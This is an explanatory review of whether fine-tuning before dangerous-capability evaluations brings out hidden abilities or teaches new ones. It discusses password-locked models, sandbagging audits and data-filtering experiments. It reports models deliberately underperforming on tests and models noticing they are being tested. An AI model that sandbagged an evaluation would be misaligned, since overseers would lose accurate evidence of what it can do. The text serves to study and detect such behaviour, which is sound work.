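# Elicited or taught? Interpreting capability gains when a model is fine-tuned for an evaluation

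## What does a higher score after fine-tuning tell an evaluator?

Elicitation fine-tuning is further training that an evaluator gives an AI model before a test to find out what the model can already do. Evaluators use it mostly in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a model that answers badly may still be able to answer well. But training can also teach a model new abilities, so a higher score may reflect an ability the model already had or one it learned during the fine-tuning.

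### Training, prompting and what prompting misses

A language model gets its abilities in stages. During pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it predicts the text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model.

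Post-training then shapes the base model, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers) and becomes more likely to answer in the same way. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. Prompting gives the model a request, perhaps with an example or two, without changing its weights.

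An evaluator who fine-tunes a model uses the same two methods, usually on a much smaller scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone. Evaluators are therefore measuring capability with methods that developers use to increase it.

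Evaluators use fine-tuning because prompting can miss some of a model's capabilities. A model's demonstrated capability is what it does under ordinary prompting. A latent capability is an ability that the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting, though "has" is harder to define here than it looks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats demonstrated capability as a lower bound, so safeguards must cover at least that much, and nobody can be certain how much more they must cover. The gap between what a model shows and what it can do may be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation after training improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The techniques it lists are better prompts, tools and repeated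 attempts, and fine-tuning is used in addition to those.

Some reasons for underperformance are mundane. The model may misread what the test wants, put a correct answer where the grading program does not check, or refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that an aversion to harmful tasks might persist even in a model trained purely to be helpful, and that a model may imitate what a human would write even when it could work out something better. Small details of the request also matter. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

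The more worrying reason is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. To sandbag on its own initiative, a model must first recognise that it is being tested, and some now do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluation company Apollo Research could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Apollo was testing behaviour rather than ability, but the same awareness would help a model sandbag on a test of ability.

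Fine-tuning overcomes at least some of these obstacles. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability behind a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting recovered it on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the most resistant models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it.

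### One gain, three possible sources

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can troubleshoot failed laboratory procedures, a skill that would help both honest students and someone trying to make a biological weapon. The test has 200 problems, each describing an experiment that went wrong. The model must name the faulty step and the remedy on its last line, which a grading program checks. With prompting alone, the model solves 60 problems, or 30%. The evaluator then fine-tunes it on 500 solved problems of the same kind, none of them from the test, and it solves 140, or 70%. The evaluator now has to explain the 40-point gain.

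Part of the gain may be format learning, in which the model learns how to lay out its answers and what the test asks for, rather than how to find the answers. Before fine-tuning, the model may have been spotting the faulty step but mentioning it only in the fourth paragraph, or it may have misunderstood the request. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example: "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and a single demonstration is enough to show which one the questioner wants.

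Learning of this sort can account for a large share of a score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) took a small Llama model for which earlier work had reported 0.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They trained it by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, and then on the test problems without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model itself gave most often. The model then scored 40.5%. One correct answer can hardly have taught it that much mathematics. However, the 0.6% came from another group's set-up. Rewarding the majority answer also makes a model more consistent, so "format" may be too narrow a word for everything that changed, and Wang and Heckel prefer "task familiarity".

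Another part of the gain may come from access to a latent capability. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model refused every problem that mentioned a pathogen, or answered immediately when it could have worked through the procedure step by step. The 500 examples then change how it uses knowledge it already has. Donoway and colleagues explain that this could take very little data, because if the model already has the ability it needs, the examples only have to identify which ability to apply. This part of the gain is the elicited gain.

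The rest of the gain is taught, meaning that it comes from knowledge or skill that the training data supplied. If the 500 solutions often mention that some enzyme loses its activity after repeated thawing, and the model did not know this, it will now solve test problems that depend on that fact. A probable real example comes from Wang and Heckel, who compared a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that various groups had fine-tuned further. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average in the published scores, but the lead nearly vanished once every model had the same preparation for the test. One version, which had trained on the output of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 model, kept an advantage, so its training seems to have given it something that familiarity with the test could not.

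Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without teaching it much of a skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which one team built models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those. On a tic-tac-toe test, training on a single winning game raised most of the models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

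### Why the two scores cannot settle it

In the invented case, the evaluator has one number, 40, which is the sum of at least three unknowns. Any split that adds up to 40 fits the result. Here are three, in percentage points. The last column adds the format and latent shares to the original 30, assuming the format points reflect answers the model could already find.

| What the training mostly did | Format learning | Latent capability | New from the data | What the model could do beforehand |
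|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the layout of answers | 30 | 5 | 5 | 65% |
| Unlocked an existing skill | 5 | 30 | 5 | 65% |
| Taught the skill | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40% |

All three models score 30% before fine-tuning and 70% after. Donoway and colleagues make the same point more generally. They note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical to an evaluator who compares only demonstrated behaviour, and that accuracy can rise with more data in either case. Treating the gain as a sum of separate columns is also a simplification, because a problem that requires both a new fact and the right layout earns its point only when the model has learned both, and there is no obvious rule for which column should get the credit.

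Knowing the training method does not help much in telling whether a gain was elicited or taught. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that describing supervised fine-tuning as copying demonstrations and reinforcement learning as discovery does not settle where a gain came from. Demonstrations from a richer source can teach behaviour the model would rarely or never have produced alone. Reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make a rare good answer common, which can still raise a benchmark score a lot.

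Taylor and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with Oak, a model whose history they knew. One team had trained it to do worse on a set of hacking puzzles unless the prompt contained a password. The password raised its score by 13 points, which is the size of the ability the team had deliberately hidden. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised the score by 35 points. An evaluator who attributed the whole rise to sandbagging would have overestimated it by 22 points. Those 22 points could come from further latent ability that the password didn't unlock, better handling of the puzzle tools, or something in the demonstration itself. Some may also be an artefact of selection, since the procedure kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test.

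The table also leaves out any ability that stays hidden after training, so the model may be capable of more than 70%. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on demonstrations that were often wrong left a model below its known level, however many they used. When the task was to explain errors in code, even good reference answers did not bring the model up to the level it reached with its password. If the solutions to the 500 problems in the invented case are mediocre, the training may have taught the model to work in a mediocre way, and the evaluator would see a large rise in the score but miss the ability that is still hidden.

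### The two errors and who pays for them

If the developer's policy is to add strict safeguards to any model that can solve half of the troubleshooting problems, whether to add them depends on how much of the gain from fine-tuning was elicited and how much was taught.

If the training mostly taught the skill, the model could solve about 40% beforehand. An evaluator who counts the taught gain as elicited will report 70% and overstate what the model could do before training. Taken far enough, this error would lead evaluators to classify any trainable model as dangerous. Redwood Research gives the example of a test for whether a model can behave harmfully only when it sees a particular date. Training could probably get even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to do that, but this would be little evidence of what it could do before. The error first affects the developer, through delay and unneeded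 safeguards, and then users, such as a student whose ordinary question about a failed experiment the model now refuses. It can also lead to a false accusation. In an exercise described by Taylor and colleagues, an honest model gained 10 points on a graduate-level science test after training on one demonstration, and the investigators continued to suspect it of sandbagging.

The opposite error is to dismiss an elicited gain as taught. If the training mostly unlocked an existing skill, the model could already solve about 65%, well over the threshold. An evaluator who assumes the training taught the skill and reports 30% understates what the model could already do. The developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. The harm would fall mostly on people with no part in the evaluation, such as victims of misuse, and users and third parties who, as Taylor and colleagues point out,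 do not know what they are exposed to. Donoway and colleagues add that eliciting a latent ability may take so little data and computing power that people with few resources could do it.

The second error looks worse for a single release decision, so a cautious evaluator has reason to treat the full 70% as the model's level. That is defensible as a safety margin, but it may be false as a claim about what the model could do before the training. A threshold that every model crosses after enough training also no longer helps anyone choose between models. A developer that runs its own tests and wants to release the model, however, will find it more convenient to conclude that the training taught the capability. Some would say the distinction matters less if an attacker could teach the model just as easily, but even that argument needs an estimate of how much effort the teaching took.

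### Evidence beyond the two scores

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure along with the result. In the invented case, the report would state what the 500 examples were, where they came from and how long the training ran. Several kinds of evidence start from that record.

One sign of whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it is how much training the higher score required. If 5 examples would have raised the score nearly as much as 500, it is harder to believe that the data taught the whole skill. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the number of model parameters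 that have to change might also distinguish elicitation from teaching.

The contents of the data matter as much as the quantity. The evaluator can check whether the 500 solutions state the facts needed to solve the test problems, or can train the model on examples that show the layout but leave out the troubleshooting. If the score rose a lot after training on such examples, the gain would be hard to attribute to teaching.

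An evaluator can compare the gain with that of a much weaker model fine-tuned on the same 500 examples. If the weaker model also climbs by 40 points, then probably either the examples teach most of what the test requires or the test rewards formatting more than skill. Taylor and colleagues used a small reference model for this comparison. One demonstration raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points, which made them less confident that a rise of that size could expose sandbagging in another model.

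Finally, the evaluator can let the model from before fine-tuning try each problem many times. If it solves a problem in 1 of every 20 attempts on average, it will usually fail that problem on an ordinary test, but it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Li and Liu regard success with more attempts as the key evidence that training has only amplified something the model already did rarely. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that never solves a problem in a thousand attempts but solves it easily after training may have needed something new from the data, or may have been refusing every time before.

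## Is there a fact about whether the model already had the capability?

Calling a gain elicited means claiming that the model had the ability before the training. Such claims are rarely puzzling when they are about people. A pianist who is asleep, for example, can still play the piano. But a neural network before fine-tuning is a fixed set of weights, and an evaluator can't tell which skills it has just by looking at them, so the claim needs a definition that an evaluator can apply. Researchers have proposed several, and they lead to different conclusions in some of the most important cases.

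### A prompt that does not supply the skill

Greenblatt and colleagues informally define a model as *exhibiting* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. The model *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. In their example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate single words from French to English may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt would show only that the model can look words up.

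Under this definition, one successful prompt shows that the model has the capability, but many failed prompts do not rule it out, because another prompt might work. Greenblatt and colleagues also define a capability as hidden relative to a party that does not know the prompt, so it could be hidden from an auditor but known to the developer. They note that their definition covers what people could exploit through prompts. It leaves out what someone could easily elicit by fine-tuning the model, so an evaluator who fine-tunes has to extend the definition from prompts to training data.

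The extension works well for vocabulary. An evaluator can fine-tune the model on 50 word pairs and test it on other words. Learning that *chien* means "dog" doesn't help the model translate *fenêtre*, so if it now translates *fenêtre* correctly, the 50 pairs did not supply the answer. Fine-tuning on the whole dictionary would supply the answers, just as pasting it into the prompt would.

Most skills that evaluators test are less like vocabulary. In the invented laboratory case, a worked solution to one failed experiment also shows how to think about others, such as by checking the controls before blaming the reagents. Each of the 500 examples therefore teaches a little of the skill while showing what the test requires. Whether data "effectively provide" a skill depends on what the learner can already do, which is what the evaluator was trying to find out. Asking whether a learner without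 the skill would succeed after seeing the data doesn't avoid this problem, because a trained chemist would learn far more from 500 worked solutions than a ten-year-old would.

### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities in terms of what people would do if they tried. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this idea to AI. They start from a view they think most practitioners hold, that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. Greenblatt and colleagues use a version of this definition that restricts the prompts.

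Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding anything. Similarly, a man who has memorised the label of every vase in a test will pass even if he can't detect a forged Ming vase.

They solve this by looking only at attempts. A model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call this "trying" for short, without assuming that the model has intentions. To test whether a model is trying, an evaluator changes the question in ways that should affect the answer and in ways that should not. For example, a model that is adding will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. The evaluator discards outputs that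 are not attempts and measures success on the rest. The fewer attempts there are, the less confident the evaluator can be in the result.

This separates refusal from inability. Suppose the laboratory model refused 120 of the 200 problems and solved 60 of the 80 it attempted. Its score would be 30%, but it would have solved 75% of the problems it attempted, which would be a fair estimate of its ability if the refused problems were no harder than the others. Harding and Sharadin interpret much safety training in the same way, as making a model less likely to attempt something harmful while leaving its success rate when it does try largely unchanged.

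Models that never attempt a task are a difficulty for Harding and Sharadin's definition. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin accept that we would want to say the training had removed the ability, but their definition might still count it as present. One fix they consider is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces text that carries out the action, but then someone has to decide how much probability is enough.

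They say that fine-tuning produces a second model, and that the evaluator must ask what its success shows about the first. They accept that if the fine-tuning needed very little computing power compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the first model already had the ability.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up their definition. A rival approach comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as an underlying property that explains and predicts success across tasks. A model's chance of success then depends on how much of the capability it has and how hard the problem is, so the question becomes how much of the capability the model already had, rather than whether it had it. This also suggests a check on low scores. If a model fails easy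 problems as often as hard ones, something other than a lack of skill is probably holding it back.

### What a model can reach on a budget

Li and Liu base their definition on probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary. The set of texts with non-zero probability is called the model's support, and it contains nearly every possible text, including correct answers to problems that the model has no realistic chance of solving. Checking whether a correct answer is in the support is therefore useless as a test of capability.

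Harding and Sharadin illustrate the same problem with an imaginary model that picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular 100-token solution about once in 10^470 attempts. The solution is in the model's support, but nobody would say that the model can troubleshoot experiments.

Li and Liu therefore ask about *accessible* support, the behaviours that a model can produce in practice with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. If post-training makes behaviour within the accessible support more likely, they call it elicitation. If it brings new behaviour within reach, they call it creation. They describe many kinds of fine-tuning with one formula:

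q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(−E(y)/β)

Here y is a possible response, p₀(y) is its probability before training, and q(y) is its probability afterwards. E(y), called energy by analogy with physics, is low for responses that the training favours. In reinforcement learning, it is the reward with a minus sign. β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The formula gives the best compromise between low average energy and staying close to the original model.

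Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 while any other answer earns 0. Training multiplies the weight of correct answers by exp(1/β), where β is a training setting. With β at 0.2, the factor is about 148, and the success rate rises from 0.1% to 13%. Halving β to 0.1 raises the factor to about 22,000 and the success rate to 96%. In both cases, training adds no solution that the model could not already write.

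However, the formula alone does not distinguish elicitation from teaching. Li and Liu show that it can describe fine-tuning on any demonstrations if one chooses the energies to fit and the starting probabilities are above zero, as they almost always are in a language model. Even training that taught a model Hungarian from scratch would then count as reweighting what was already there. Only the budget rules out such cases, and Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no single correct estimator.

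They distinguish four regimes. The last column applies them to the laboratory case.

| Regime | Before training | How the score rises | Laboratory case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model produces the behaviour reliably | Training stabilises it | The model finds the faulty step but lays out its answers inconsistently |
| Tail reweighting | The behaviour is rare but appears over many attempts | Training makes it common | The model solves a problem once in 200 attempts |
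| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success needs a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or rewards for partial progress change how the model reaches an answer | The model must rule out six causes in turn and loses track after two |
| Unsupported | The behaviour is out of reach | New information or a different learning process is needed | The diagnosis depends on a fact the model has never met |

Barrier-crossing discovery does not fit the split between elicited and taught gains. For example, a model might learn to complete long diagnoses because a program rewarded its partial progress. No example showed it the method, so the gain was not clearly taught, but the model could not complete these diagnoses before, so the gain was not clearly elicited either.

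The definitions also conflict. Suppose the model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is trying every time. On Li and Liu's definition, training that makes it reliable is elicitation, because anyone who can run a few thousand attempts could already get the solution. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, so on their definition the model gained a new ability. More measurement would not settle this, because both sides can accept the same results. Which definition to choose depends on how the model will be used. One success in 1,000 is very useful to someone who can check answers automatically, but almost useless to someone who must spend a week in the lab testing each one.

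### What researchers find inside the networks

The definitions so far rely mostly on what models produce. Researchers can also examine a network's internal workings to see what fine-tuning changed.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small networks on artificial tasks so that they would know what each network had learned. In one experiment, they trained a network to count letters in strings, and the task was nearly always to count a's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. The network could get these right by counting a's and adding one, and it seems to have done so. When they removed between 5 and 15 neurons, it went back to counting a's and got worse at the new task. The original skill was still there, and the researchers call the thin addition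 to it a wrapper.

They also worked with language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned some models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same final training to a control model that had never seen stories with twists. Before this last stage, an automatic classifier found twists in 12% of the stories written by two of the fine-tuned models, the same rate as for the control.

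| Steps of retraining | Two models that had once learned twists | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

The models looked alike at the start and ended up close together. Their different histories showed only in how quickly they got there. The percentages are noisy (a third model went from 88% to 50% and back to 75%), so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

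These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can hide a skill without destroying it. They are weaker evidence about gains, because the model was known to have the skill before fine-tuning suppressed and later restored it, and in an ordinary evaluation nobody knows whether the model already had the skill. Jain and colleagues also report a case where fine-tuning taught a new skill. When b's had been rare in the original training, the network could not count them at first. It learned to during fine-tuning, but only with a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step) and on data where the add-one shortcut sometimes failed.

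In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red shapes, then prompted it for small blue ones, which it had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. Adding the network's own internal signal for "blue" during generation worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and so did exaggerating the colour in the prompt. So for about 2,000 steps or more, the model could draw small blue shapes with either of these methods but did not do so with ordinary prompts.

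Unlike the dictionary in the translation example, the internal signal was not enough to supply the skill, because the same intervention failed before about 6,000 steps. Two quite different methods also began to work at about the same time, as one would expect if the network had just acquired something that both could use. In a further test on photographs of faces, Park and colleagues could get a generator to produce women in hats by intervening on its internal signals, although ordinary prompts still failed after two million steps. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial images. Language skills may not appear so abruptly.

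In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the question to language models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares base models with "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. The researchers had a base model write the text and used what the thinking model had learned to steer the base model between kinds of reasoning. If this combination matches the thinking model's performance, training has probably taught the thinking model when to use mechanisms that the base model already had. The combination recovered very different shares of the performance of models trained by reinforcement learning and those trained on another model's answers, so the two kinds of training seem to have different effects.

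Reviews of the recent literature lean towards elicitation. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) describes several studies that distinguish a model's ability to do a task from how an input activates that ability, and that find fine-tuning mostly changes the activation. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a widespread view that supervised fine-tuning mainly brings out what pretraining put in, citing findings that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a base model into a well-behaved assistant and that the changes fall mostly on words that carry style. But these findings concern an assistant's manner, which is very different from the ability to troubleshoot an experiment. The same review cites evidence that forcing new knowledge into a model through supervised fine-tuning makes it invent more facts, which suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model new things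 but may also damage it.

However, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, fine-tuning can give a small network a feature that was absent from its pretraining while keeping the features it had. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d, the size of the input. A theorem about two-layer networks is weak evidence about large language models, but it does rule out the general claim that fine-tuning can only rearrange existing features.

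### The case against a boundary

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still doubt that a boundary separates having a capability from lacking it. With enough data and computing power, developers can train a large network to do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin themselves see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. An evaluator can increase the training data from one example to a thousand, and then to a trillion tokens, without passing a point where eliciting an ability becomes teaching it.

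The sceptic's better argument is that skills are made of smaller skills, and a model can have the parts without the whole. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained models on separate functions such as f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models acquire the combination. It is unclear whether they already had that capability, because they had learned the separate functions but had never combined them.

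The amount of training a model needs to combine skills it already has seems to vary. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had already learned the component skills improved significantly on the combined task after only 50 examples of it. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, models that practised single insertions or single deletions gained little or nothing on tasks that mixed the two, while models that practised mixed sequences improved clearly. The models had to learn how to switch between skills and pass the result of one to the next.

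The laboratory model could be in the same position. It may know how enzymes behave, read a protocol accurately and reason well about controls, but still fail to combine these skills on one problem. If fine-tuning on 50 examples fixes that, an evaluator could call the gain elicited, because the examples contained no new biology, or taught, because the model learned to combine what it knew. The answer can also change with the budget of attempts or training examples. A model that fails to find a solution in 10 attempts may find it in 10,000, and a skill that does not appear after 5 examples may appear after 50.

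### A matter of degree

The best reply is to treat the distinction between eliciting and teaching as one of degree, relative to a stated budget. Whether a model reaches 65% after training on five examples that contain no troubleshooting advice is an ordinary factual question. So is whether it gets there faster, as the story-writing models did, than a comparable model that never learned the skill. Saying that a model "already had" a capability then means that it needed little training, on data that did not contain the skill. Donoway and colleagues try to make "little" precise by counting bits.

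If we accept this reply, we give up on an answer that holds for every budget. An evaluator who allows 5 examples and another who allows 5,000 can reach opposite verdicts about the same model, and both can be right. Some cases are still clear, since a model that needs one example to put its answers in the right place differs from one that needs a textbook. But the cases near a safety threshold may not be clear.

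The right budget depends on the purpose of the evaluation, such as testing what an attacker with plausible resources could do, and can't be determined from the weights. A rule that requires safeguards once a model "can solve" half of the troubleshooting problems is therefore incomplete until it specifies a budget. If a developer leaves the budget open, it can choose one after seeing the scores.

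## What happens when we know whether the skill is there?

To choose a sensible training budget, an evaluator would need to know how much training it usually takes to bring out a skill a model already has, and how much it takes to teach one it lacks. Researchers can't measure this on ordinary models, because nobody knows which skills those models had before fine-tuning. They have therefore built some models with a hidden skill that they can show is there, and others that were trained without the relevant data. They then fine-tune these models and measure how much data it takes to raise the score.

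### Skills hidden behind a password

A password-locked model does a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning capable models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The password was an ordinary sentence ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"), and the training also included wrong passwords, which the models learned to ignore. The researchers could measure the hidden skill by supplying the password, then fine-tune the model on prompts without the password and see how much of the skill came back.

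Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the error in a piece of code, and answering MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, provided the model trained on it many times. Going from 4 demonstrations to 512 added little. MMLU, however, needed a few hundred examples. They suggest that this is because a whole program or solution gives the model more information than a single letter does, and is harder to memorise. An evaluator who stopped after training on ten multiple-choice answers could have mistaken a hidden skill for a missing one.

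It also matters whether the model can easily imitate the demonstrations. On the code explanations, fine-tuning on good reference answers was not enough, but fine-tuning on answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate brought it very close to its performance with the password. Evaluators of ordinary models have no such answers to use.

In another experiment, the demonstrations covered only some of the locked skills. Training on 512 solutions from one area of mathematics fully restored performance in the other areas. On MMLU, the effect on other subjects varied but was often strong. When a model had locked skills in both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped to unlock the other. Much of this held even when each domain had its own password. A few hundred answers in one group of subjects can hardly have taught the model the others, so these gains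 are among the clearest examples of elicitation. The lock spread in the same way, with models underperforming in categories that the locking data had left out, as if a single mechanism controlled whether they tried to answer correctly.

As a sanity check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the same weak model they already imitated without the password. This should have changed nothing, but it slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. The weak answers contained no skill that the locked models were missing, so the training must have weakened the lock. The effect was strongest when training ran four times as long as with good demonstrations, and it was too small to explain the main results. Still, the lock is probably fragile if merely disturbing the weights can weaken it.

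One reason for this may be that the locks were added after the model had already learned the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small networks that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Some networks first learned all 32 functions and then learned to leave out half of them unless they saw a password. Others had the lock in their training data from the beginning, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Both amounts were small, but if an ordinary model's underperformance began in pretraining, the larger amount may be the better guide to how much data it would need.

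Fine-tuning can also fail to recover a skill that is certainly there. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced demonstrations with rewards for correct answers, they recovered most of the performance on programs and code explanations, but only if the locked model sometimes got the answer right without the password. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward, and the results were worse.

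### Harder locks and mixed results

In experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues, only fine-tuning recovered the programming skill of the most resistant models. Steering (adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs) failed even on multiple-choice questions. Combining techniques seemed to help.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) has since reported success with internal signals. Its intervention matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also worked on programming, although on locked models the researchers had built themselves. On locked models released by another group, it closed 99% and 94% of the gap to performance with the password for two versions of Mistral, but only 44% for a Gemma model. When two very different methods recover the same performance, it is more likely that the model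 already had the skill.

Fine-tuning was much less reliable in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The results for two locked versions of the Mistral base model depended heavily on the lock. A "circuit-broken" model is locked by disrupting its internal signals.

| Method | Password-locked model | Circuit-broken model |
|---|---|---|
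| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights (average of five trials) | 28% | 58% |

With the password lock, the fine-tuning results also varied widely from trial to trial. An evaluator who tried only one method could have missed about half of the accuracy the other method reached. Which method failed depended on how the skill was hidden. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, especially if the evaluator tried only one training recipe.

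Evaluators may also lack a reliable source of correct answers. Ryd and colleagues report in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* that training under a weak supervisor can still elicit the capabilities of sandbagging models if it combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

### Honest models improve too

These experiments tested whether training could recover a skill that researchers knew was there. The UK AI Security Institute's exercise on sandbagging was a harder test of whether investigators who didn't know which models were hiding skills could find out by training them. Taylor and colleagues gave the investigators five models. For each test, the investigators fine-tuned the models on one correct demonstration from a stronger model.

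Training removed the sandbagging every time, raising each sandbagging model above the level it reached with its password. But honest models also improved on some tests, by 10 points in two cases and by much more on tic-tac-toe. The investigators classified only two of the five models correctly, compared with one before they were allowed to use training. This was partly because they ran out of time to train on tasks that involved tools, and one of the sandbagging models underperformed only on a task of that kind.

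They also tested whether training on one task improved performance on others, hoping that sandbaggers would improve across tasks and honest models only on the task they were trained on. Cedar, a sandbagging model, fit this pattern, gaining 17 points on hacking puzzles after a single science demonstration. But an honest reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after one programming demonstration, the same as it gained from a demonstration of the reasoning tasks themselves. Oak, the sandbagger that hid only its hacking skill, barely improved at hacking after training on other tasks. Improvement on other tasks therefore did not reliably distinguish sandbaggers from honest models.

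The honest models' gains may also have been elicited, since one demonstration can hardly have taught them much science. If so, the training brought out ability that nobody had hidden and that the models had failed to show for ordinary reasons. A quick gain may therefore be decent evidence of latent capability but poor evidence of sandbagging. The exercise involved only a handful of models and one team of investigators, so it can't show how often such a test would mislead.

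### Skills the model never learned

For the opposite case, researchers need a model that lacks the skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a useful standard for removing a capability: restoring it should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. One way to measure that effort is to train a model without the relevant data and then teach it the capability.

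O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with dual-use biology, knowledge that has both legitimate and harmful uses. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they removed documents containing two or more terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dual-use biology but about as well on other subjects.

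The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed, over 10,000 steps, and they report that the models resisted this training. For comparison, they tested safeguards added to unfiltered models after pretraining to suppress the same knowledge, and these failed more than ten times sooner. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as showing that up to 305 million tokens are needed to recover the lost performance. The two descriptions differ on whether the filtered models had caught up by the end, but both put the amount of training in the hundreds of millions of tokens.

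The difference between the two kinds of model was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The unfiltered models quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. Text with little or nothing about dual-use biology can disrupt whatever is suppressing that knowledge, but it can't teach the missing biology to a model that has never seen it.

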